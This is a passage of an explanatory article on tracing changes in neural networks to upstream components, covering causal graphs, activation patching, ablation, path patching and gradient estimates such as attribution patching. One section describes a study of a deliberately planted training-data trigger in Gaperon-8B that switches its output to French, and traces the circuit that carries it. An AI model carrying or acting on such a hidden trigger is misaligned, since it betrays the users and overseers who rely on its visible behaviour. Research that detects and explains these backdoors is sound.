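# Tracing widespread changes in a neural network to a few upstream components

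## What does it mean to trace many downstream changes to a few upstream components?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in the field often compare two states of a network and try to explain the difference. They may run a language model on one prompt it answers and another it refuses, or run the same prompt before and after further training. Either comparison can reveal thousands of internal values that differ. Most may differ only because an earlier value did, just as one wrong figure in a spreadsheet changes every cell that depends on it. Tracing the changes upstream means finding where they began and measuring how much of the later difference each starting point accounts for.

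To find where a change began, a researcher needs to know which values in the network feed into which others, and how strongly. A list of the largest differences isn't enough, because later steps can amplify a small early change. The unit that changed most may only have passed on a change in its inputs.

### The parts of a network

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two modules. The attention module consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. A neuron is a single entry in one of the network's internal vectors, and its value on a given input is its activation.

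Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out how the modules combine. Each module adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which every later module takes its input. After layer ℓ the stream holds

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the vector for the input and each bracket holds the outputs of one layer's two modules. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream along the way. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate the term that any one module put there.

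Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature is a weighted combination of many neurons, is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A "component" is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on, whether a neuron, a head, a layer or a feature.

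### The network as a causal graph

A network's computational graph has a node for each component and an arrow from each component to every component that takes in its output. In a transformer, the graph is directed and acyclic because every arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one. In models that generate text from left to right, no arrow runs from a later token to an earlier one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) argue that this computational graph is also a causal graph because it fits the definition of a structural causal model. Such a model has outside variables, whose values come from beyond the model, and inside variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes. In a network, the prompt supplies the outside variables, the activations and outputs are the inside variables, and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fix the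 functions. The causal model describes the network's own arithmetic, and McGrath and colleagues make no claim about whether the network has learned anything about causes in the world.

The notation for setting a variable comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As *External Validity* (2015) sets out, his do-operator, written do(X = x), replaces the equation that normally computes X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of it. Observing that X equals x is different, because whatever gave X that value may have changed other variables too. In a neural network, the do-operation amounts to overwriting an activation in the middle of a run and letting the later layers compute from the new value. Activation patching, which copies in the value from another run, is one common form.

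Researchers in other sciences seldom have this much access. McGrath and colleagues note that anyone studying a network knows the causal model with certainty, down to the individual parameter, and can read every variable at once and run long chains of interventions quickly. In medicine, even a randomised trial cannot isolate some effects. Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that isolating them would require testing the same person both with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. A researcher with a network can rerun the same prompt as often as she likes, changing one value each time.

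The arrows alone carry little information, though, because every module reads from the residual stream, so each earlier module has an arrow to each later one. A transformer with 32 layers has 64 modules and therefore 2,016 arrows at a single token position, even without dividing the modules into heads or neurons. Some of these arrows may have no effect. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) allows for this in causal models generally, where the graph supplied with a set of equations can contain arrows that the equations do not use. Finding out which connections matter, and how much, requires measurement.

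### Direct and total effects in a four-variable example

Take a network with an input u and three units: a = 2u, b = 3u and c = a + b. The table gives its values in four runs.

| Run | u | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Raise u by 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Leave u at 1, set a to 4 by hand | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Raise u by 1, hold a and b at baseline | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Raising u by 1 moves a by 2, b by 3 and c by 5. As u varies, all four quantities rise and fall together, and one could predict b exactly from a alone. But setting a by hand changes c but leaves b the same, because a and b are correlated only through u.

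The total effect of one variable on another is how much the second changes when the first changes and everything after it is free to respond. The total effect of u on c is 5. The direct effect is the change that remains when we hold all intermediate variables fixed, as in the last row of the table. The direct effect of u on c is zero because u affects c only through a and b. In a linear network like this one, we can also calculate the total effect by multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products, a rule that *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models* traces back to Wright. The path through a contributes 2 × 1 and the path through b contributes 3 × 1, for a total of 5.

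The two kinds of effect can work in opposite directions. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, so the pill lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, though it may also raise the risk directly. The same thing happens in the toy network if its last equation becomes c = 3a − 2b. Raising u by 1 still raises a by 2 and b by 3, but c gains 6 from the change in a and loses 6 from the change in b. An output can therefore stay the same even when components upstream of it change.

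Real networks are nonlinear, so a direct effect can depend on the values at which the intermediate variables are held, which it does not in a linear system. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If his aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the drug has no direct effect, but if it is held at a normal dose, the drug has one. For networks, McGrath and colleagues hold all other components at the values they had in the unaltered run. They also point out that in a language model only components at the final token position can affect the next-token prediction directly. A component at an earlier position can affect it only through at least one attention head, so, like u, it has a direct effect of zero but may have a large total effect.

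Terminology varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the measurement that McGrath and colleagues call the total effect of a component. Mueller and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the component as a stage on the way to the output, so their "total effect" is the effect of changing the input, which doesn't single out any component. McGrath and colleagues' usage is more convenient for following changes from one component to the next because it treats the component itself as the cause.

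### What full access leaves open

Knowing all of a neural network's equations is not enough to explain its behavior. A post by the Stanford AI Lab notes that deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems whose arithmetic anyone can follow, but that following it does not reveal whether a model is fair or safe to deploy. Answering such questions also requires choosing which variables to use to describe the computation. The post gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers using three hidden neurons. One hypothesis is that one of these neurons holds the sum of the first two inputs. This can be tested by running the network on 1, 3, 5 and on 4, 5, 6, then copying that neuron's value from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 9 to 14, since the neuron now supplies 4 + 5 and the third input is still 5. In a large model, the number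 of such hypotheses is astronomical.

The architecture does not settle the choice of unit either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. According to Mueller and colleagues, each kind of unit has drawbacks. Layers are few enough to test one by one, but each serves too many functions at once. Neurons are numerous but finite in number. Directions can match a concept more closely, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding the useful ones generally requires training extra parameters that are not part of the original network.

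The choice of variables can change the causal account. In the four-variable example, replace a and b with their sum p = a + b and their difference q = a − b. The network is unchanged, but now c = p. Before, a and b both carried the influence of u to c. Now p carries all of it and q carries none, although q still changes whenever u does. This matters in the residual stream because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual neurons, and a direction such as p is as good a candidate for a variable as a or b. The choice also affects what "a few components" means. One layer out of 32 is a single component if we count layers, but it may contain thousands of neurons.

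A researcher also has to choose the contrast, because every effect is a difference between two settings. Pearl's definitions include the reference value explicitly. In a network, the alternative setting for a component might be zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a prompt with a different answer. From the baseline in the table, setting a to zero lowers c by 2, while setting it to the value it takes when u is 2 raises c by 2. Both figures are correct because each is the effect of a different change to a.

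Changes are harder to trace between two models than between two prompts, because further training changes the functions themselves, while a new prompt changes only the outside variables. Suppose training turns b = 3u into b = 4u. If u is 1, b rises from 3 to 4 and c rises from 5 to 6, even though the equation for c hasn't changed. Both changes come from a single altered equation. In practice, training can adjust all the weights at once, so there may be a great many altered equations and no short list of sources to find.

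### Changed, causing and controlling units

If a researcher finds that certain units behave differently when a model refuses a request, she can't conclude from this alone that they caused the refusal, or that she could use them to bring one about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only that one can decode refusal from the layer. Earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, as u affects both a and b. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect under the conditions tested. This still doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that her intervention will work on new kinds of prompt.

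Of the units that cause a change, some originate it and others pass it on. In the example, when u rises from 1 to 2, c rises by 5. If we hold a at its old value, c rises by only 3, so a passed on 2 of the 5. Unit a therefore helps cause the change in c but does not originate it.

A component can control a downstream change without having caused it. For example, the last equation could include a unit w that is normally zero, so that c = a + b + w. After u has risen to 2 and c to 10, setting w to −5 brings c back to 5, even though w stayed at zero when u rose and caused none of the change. But a and b keep their raised values, and any other unit that depended on them would still be off. Resetting u restores all of these units at once, which is why finding a source is useful in practice.

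Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may identify an internal mechanism and confirm by intervention that it is a cause of a behaviour, yet still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Other components may compensate for the edit, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. Even when a direction successfully steers a model towards or away from refusal, it may be one of several structures that affect refusal.

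### One source with many targets, or many sources with one output

Total effects fit naturally into a table with a row for each upstream component and a column for each downstream unit, which one may call an effect map. For a change of 1 in each source, the example gives:

| Source | Effect on a | Effect on b | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| a | – | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | – | 1 |

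Most research on the causes of network behaviour starts from one output, such as the probability of a particular next word, and looks for the components that contributed to it. For example, the exhaustive searches that Mueller and colleagues describe score each candidate component by its effect on one output measure, and attribution graphs trace active features back from the output on one prompt. The result is often a circuit, a subgraph of components that together carry out a behaviour.

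To trace widespread change to a few sources, a researcher must show that the rows for a small number of components account for most of the effects across the whole table. A short list of causes for one output does not establish this. A component in the last layer can dominate the column for one word and have almost nothing downstream of it. Conversely, when c = 3a − 2b, the input u changes both intermediate units, but a search that started from c would miss it because the two effects cancel. Rows and columns also take different amounts of work to fill. The row for u takes one intervention, because the researcher can read every later value from the same run, whereas a column takes a separate intervention on every candidate source.

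## How does intervening on one component measure its effects on everything after it?

Researchers usually measure a component's effects by activation patching, in which they copy an internal value from one run of a model into another. They change nothing else in the second run, so any change in its later values or output is an effect of the inserted value.

### Activation patching in three runs

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

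1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a matched prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved value from the clean run. All later layers compute from the new value.

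She then compares the patched output with the other two. A shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" means that the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. When Lincroft and colleagues copied across only the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower", the prediction changed to "Paris". Researchers repeat the patched run for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

To measure the size of the shift, they often use logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" gives one score per run. The patch then closes this share of the gap between the two original runs:

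recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the four-variable network above, a = 2u, b = 3u and c = a + b. If u is 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, c is 10 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run. Copying the clean value of a into the corrupted run gives c = 4 + 3 = 7, which recovers 40% of the difference. Recovery can also exceed 100%. If c = 3a − b, the clean and corrupted values of c are 6 and 3, and the same patch gives 12 − 3 = 9, a recovery of 200%. The patch overshoots because b keeps its corrupted value of 3, so less is subtracted than in the clean run, where b is 6.

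High recovery is less informative near the last layer. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words generated by random walks on a grid or a ring, then patched the whole residual stream at the final token. At late layers, the patch transferred almost all of the model's preference for the clean graph. But the model computes its next prediction from the stream at that position, so a late patch there replaces nearly everything that determines the output. The result shows that the information had reached the final token by those layers, but not where it came from.

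The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In their example, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this increase passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's total effect, though Vig and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, call it an indirect effect.

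### Noising and denoising

Putting a clean value into a corrupted run, as in the landmark example, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted value into a clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that denoising tests whether a value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

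Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. Suppose a unit C depends on two others, A and B, and all three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. If C needs both A and B, denoising only one of them has no effect because the other is still off, but noising either one turns C off. If C needs only one of them, noising only one has no effect because the other keeps C on, but denoising either one turns C on. The two procedures estimate different quantities, so a component that seems unimportant in one may matter in the other.

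Denoising can also make a late component look like the source. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean value already includes the effects of everything before it. Denoising the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising, by contrast, identifies the neuron, the head and both words.

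Both procedures detect only what differs between the prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss components that encode that the answer should be a country, because they have the same value in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching first with prompts that differ only slightly, then checking a proposed circuit on a wide range of prompts.

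### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

A researcher without a matched prompt can still ablate a component, which means removing its contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampled ablation replaces it with its value on another input. Noising is resampled ablation with a deliberately chosen input.

Each choice can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6 and we set it to zero, later layers may respond to the strange value as well as to the missing information. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying the models that score outputs during training, zero ablation takes a model outside its normal states by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning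 for most activations. But a neuron that is always close to either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value it never takes.

Resampling gives the component a value it really takes, but that value may not fit with the rest of the network. In the four-variable example, a is always two-thirds of b, so putting a = 2 into a run where b = 6 creates a pair that no input could produce. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer resampling from matched prompts because it tends to disturb the model less than zero or mean ablation and lets the researcher choose which information to change.

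One older method of corrupting the prompt adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. They also report tentative evidence that some corruptions make the model behave abnormally, and recommend swapping key words for comparable ones instead of adding noise.

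### From one output score to an effect map

So far each patched run has yielded one number, the change in an output score. Recording every later value from the same run fills one row of an effect map. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, does this for transformers that read the gene activity of single cells instead of text. For each source feature, the procedure is:

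1. Run the model on one cell and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. At the source layer, split the stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, set the chosen feature to zero, and apply the resulting change to the stream.
3. Run the remaining layers from the altered stream.
4. At each later layer, split the original and altered streams into features and subtract, which gives the change in every feature.
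5. Repeat for 200 cells and average the changes.

Step 2 adds to the stream only the difference that removing the feature makes to the autoencoder's output, so anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce stays in place. Removing a feature sets it to zero, which is a less unusual value for a feature than for most neurons. In one of the models, the autoencoders let only 32 of 4,608 features be active at a time, so any given feature is usually at zero. The method requires many repeated runs, with 24,776 needed for 120 source features.

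Raw changes are hard to compare across units because a change of 2 may be large for one and trivial for another. Kendiukhov uses Cohen's d, which is the mean change divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how much values vary from input to input. Versions of d differ in which standard deviation they use, and the invented examples below use the standard deviation of the changes. A change counts as an effect only if d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change has the same sign as the average change in more than 70% of cells.

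The second rule rejects effects that are large on average but go in the opposite direction on too many inputs. Suppose ablating a component raises a unit's activation by 2 on six of ten inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other four. The mean change is 1.12 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so d is about 1 and the effect easily passes the first rule. But it fails the second, because only 60% of the changes have the same sign as the mean.

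A component's downstream reach is the number of units that pass. The next table gives invented values of d for two components, P and Q, and six later units. We assume all the effects pass the consistency rule.

| Source | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Reach at 0.25 | Reach at 0.5 | Reach at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
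| Q | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.5, P reaches more units than Q, but at a threshold of 1, P reaches none and Q still reaches three. Kendiukhov describes the thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and expects other thresholds to give different counts. A claim that one component reaches more units than another is therefore more convincing if it holds at several thresholds.

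Reach also depends on the number of inputs. If a component has no average effect on a unit and the changes are normally distributed around zero, d will still pass the 0.5 threshold by chance about 4% of the time with 20 inputs, but almost never with 200. In a map with thousands of columns, a 4% rate produces many false effects. Kendiukhov's larger map of the cell model Geneformer, in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), used 20 cells for each feature. Early components also have more units after them, so comparisons between layers should use the share of later units reached instead of the raw count.

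A negative d means that removing the source lowered the target, so the source had been raising it. Kendiukhov calls such links inhibitory, though a reader would expect the opposite.

### Isolating one edge or route

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that two different arrangements can look the same in an effect map because it records total effects. Component A may affect the output only through B, or A may affect the output directly while B uses A's value to strengthen or weaken the result. Path patching can distinguish these arrangements because it lets the changed value of A reach only a chosen receiver.

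Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, isolate the edge from a sender to a receiver as follows. They first save the activations from an original prompt and an altered one. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the altered prompt and all other attention heads frozen at their original values. They save the value the receiver computes in this run. Finally, they run the original prompt again with only the receiver changed to this saved value, and measure the output.

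Freezing the other heads prevents them from carrying the change to the receiver. The MLPs still recompute, so a path from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as part of the edge. The meaning of "direct effect" in a paper therefore depends on which components are frozen.

A route can also run through several components. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a general method that copies parts of the graph until each route has its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. On input x, it computes

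G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each route: through both layers, through either layer alone, or through neither. Labelling the copies separately gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the route through both layers, the researcher gives x₃ a different input and leaves the other three copies alone. If the output stays the same, that route did not matter for this pair of inputs.

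A route can pass through or skip each module, so each added module doubles the number of routes. The 32-layer transformer described earlier has 2,016 arrows, few enough to test one by one, but its 64 modules give 2⁶⁴ routes, or about 18 quintillion. Testing them all at a thousand runs a second would take more than 500 million years, and splitting modules into heads or adding token positions creates even more routes.

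Researchers therefore test sets of routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose a set of important routes, feed an altered input to all the others at once, and measure how far the result departs from the full model's. They tried this on induction, in which a model predicts "athan" after "N" if "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. Their model had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than treating the two heads responsible for induction as irrelevant, and 100% means it matches the full model's prediction error on every example. Their first hypothesis, which included 15 routes in their running example, scored 28.2%. Adding routes by which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%.

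### A trigger that switches the output language

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied patching to Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data. Three Latin words (nine tokens) switch the model's output from English to French. This is a convenient test case for finding the components that connect the trigger to the switch, because the input is short and harmless and the change in output is easy to measure.

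In the clean run, the model read English text followed by the trigger. In the corrupted run, random noise replaced the vectors of the trigger tokens. The score was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues used 100 prompts with five draws of noise each. The median score was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. When they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens as a control, the median was −0.5, so the words alone were not enough to cause the switch to French.

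To trace how the signal reached the last position, Kulumba and colleagues first restored the clean residual stream there, one layer at a time. Recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring the stream at all the trigger positions gave about 100% recovery from the first layer on, so the information was already in the input, and attention heads had to bring it together. But when the researchers patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, none recovered more than about 3%. The ten strongest together accounted for about 20–25%.

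Patching the MLP in the last layer had the largest single effect, recovering 62%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across prompts. The attention module in layer 17 was next at 22%, but its effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. The MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had negative effects of 5% to 20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to a mismatch between the clean patched activation and the corrupted ones around it, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French.

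In the noising direction, they replaced the stream at the last position with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. Doing this at any layer removed the switch to French, so they conclude that the whole circuit runs through that position. The evidence for this is strongest in the middle layers. The last position holds the trigger's final token, so corrupting it at the first layer damages the trigger itself, and near the last layer the stream at that position determines almost the whole prediction. In the middle layers, the other trigger tokens were intact at earlier positions, but later heads didn't rebuild the signal from them.

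Kulumba and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's activations. In much of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labelled the triggered text as English, even though overwriting the last position at those layers removed the switch. Looking only for signs of French there would have missed the signal. The study suggests that the signal travels in directions unrelated to ordinary French, but this is less certain because the difference between French and English had no stable direction at those layers.

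The choice of corruption affected some results. In six of the ten cases that Kulumba and colleagues inspected, the noise produced garbled text instead of normal English. They repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with common English words instead of adding noise. The result for the last MLP changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. But restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect with common words and only 1% with noise. The signal may therefore reach the last position earlier than the noise experiments suggest.

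Ranking components by their effect on the output would put the last MLP first, though it has no later layer to influence. The heads that assemble the signal are earlier in the network than nearly everything else, yet each looks negligible by this measure. The study scored only one output, so it fills one column of an effect map and does not show how many other units the trigger changed. It also has interpretable results for only one trigger, in one size of model. Results for a second trigger, for German, were too noisy to interpret, possibly because the model had seen little German in training.

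## How can effects be estimated without running every intervention?

Exact activation patching takes a separate model run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count about 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, processes a 1,024-token prompt. At a thousand runs a second, patching every activation for one pair of prompts would take about a month, and researchers usually want averages over many pairs. They therefore estimate most effects from gradients and keep exact patching for a shortlist.

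### Attribution patching

Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, with all later layers free to respond. A patch changes a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's values in the clean and corrupted runs. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates it as

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each entry of a. The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it treats this rate as constant over the whole patch.

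Two ordinary runs give δ for every component, and one backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train networks, gives all the gradients. These three passes can replace billions of patched runs.

Suppose M(a) = a² and the patch raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The estimate is too low because the slope rises from 2 to 4 as a increases.

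Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of the estimate and then patch them exactly, starting from the top. This exposes overestimates, but underestimates do more harm because a component whose estimate is far too low may never be patched.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extend the estimate from components to edges. A given change in the residual stream has the same effect on a receiver whichever component made it, so one gradient at the receiver's input serves every edge that leads there:

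edge estimate = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient at the receiver's input

A single backward pass computes all these gradients. Syed and colleagues keep the edges with the largest absolute estimates as the circuit. They tested the method on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and compared it with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges exactly and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching matched the known circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks.

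The estimates were much less accurate as measurements of effect size. On the third task, in which a small model completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues compared them with exact edge patching and found an R² of only 0.27. The line of best fit suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. They may be good enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones, but an effect map also has to show how large each effect is.

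Attribution patching also needs a corrupted prompt, which supplies δ. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without a corrupted prompt. Its method takes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that these gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings matched or beat those from edge attribution patching and its variants. But without δ, a score does not estimate the effect of any particular change, so it cannot be used as an entry in an effect map.

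### Backward passes for columns, forward passes for rows

A backward pass starts from one target and applies the chain rule back through the network. This gives the target's rate of change with respect to each earlier value, which provides an estimate of a whole column of the effect map. The target can be any later unit, not only the output score.

The chain rule also works in the other direction. In forward mode, the researcher chooses a change δ at one source and carries its first-order effects forward alongside the ordinary values. The pass gives an estimated change for every later unit, which fills a row. The result is a Jacobian-vector product, the table of all derivatives (the Jacobian) multiplied by δ, but the computer never has to build the Jacobian itself. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses such a product to find how moving one activation changes a language model's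 logits for its whole vocabulary.

In the four-variable network, a = 2u, b = 3u and c = a + b. A forward pass from a change of 1 in u gives changes of 2 in a, 3 in b and 5 in c. A backward pass from c gives the change in c per unit change in each other variable, which is 1 for a, 1 for b and 5 for u. Both sets of numbers are exact because the network is linear.

Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work out the cost of a full table of derivatives. Forward mode takes one pass per source and reverse mode takes one pass per target. For an invented map with 1,000 attention heads as sources and 50,000 later features as targets, the number of passes for each pair of prompts, not counting the initial runs, is:

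| Method | One source, all targets | All sources, one target | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forward mode | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reverse mode | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

A forward-mode pass takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary run, according to *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025). Baydin and colleagues estimate that a reverse-mode pass typically takes as much computation as two to three runs. Reverse mode also needs more memory, because the computer must store intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them.

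Forward mode therefore saves no compute on a row of the map, since one patched run gives the exact row with about half the compute. Gradients save compute on columns, but for a full map only when there are fewer targets than sources. A researcher who wants to know whether 100 changed features share an upstream source can run 100 backward passes and estimate the effect of every earlier component on each feature. She could instead add the features and run one pass, but a source that raises some of them and lowers others might then appear to have no effect.

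### Flat regions and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs in attention heads, which compare a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each token they can read from. A function called softmax then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. When one weight is close to one, the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

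Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 6, so its weight is 0.998. A patch that lowers this score by 8 reduces the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. A linear estimate from the original gradient gives a fall of only 0.02.

To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs.

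Gradient-based estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. An estimate that makes the indirect effect 10% too large gives −4.95, and the total shrinks to 0.05, a tenth of its true size. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates addresses this problem. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, and the average no longer shows whether the component raises or lowers the score.

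AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, it needed fewer exact patches to find important components than the alternatives did, though plain attribution patching already outperformed the other methods.

The gradient of the output score can also be zero in the unpatched run, which makes the estimated effect of every component zero. KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's predictions have moved, has this problem because it is never negative and equals zero in the unpatched run, so it is at its minimum there. Syed and colleagues point this out, and they instead use measures such as the difference between two logits.

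### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, another way to deal with flat regions, averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ and multiplies the average by δ. In the example M(a) = a², the slope rises steadily from 2 to 4 and averages 3, so the method gives the true effect, 3. With enough points, it recovers the exact effect of patching one component.

Integrating gradients along the path saves no work when done for one component at a time, since a single patched run gives the same answer. Researchers save work by moving all components along the path together, so that ten points need only ten forward and ten backward passes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the edge version, EAP-IG, as a remedy for gradients that are close to zero in the clean run.

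When all components move together, each score includes part of the interactions between them. Suppose M = xy and both x and y go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, because the other is still zero. Along the joint path, the gradient of M with respect to x equals y, which averages ½, so x gets a score of ½, and so does y.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of attribution patching for a single component. They write the true effect as

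true effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation, so it describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ therefore approximates the error from treating the gradient as constant. If H does not change too abruptly along the patch, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ. Halving δ then divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

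Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

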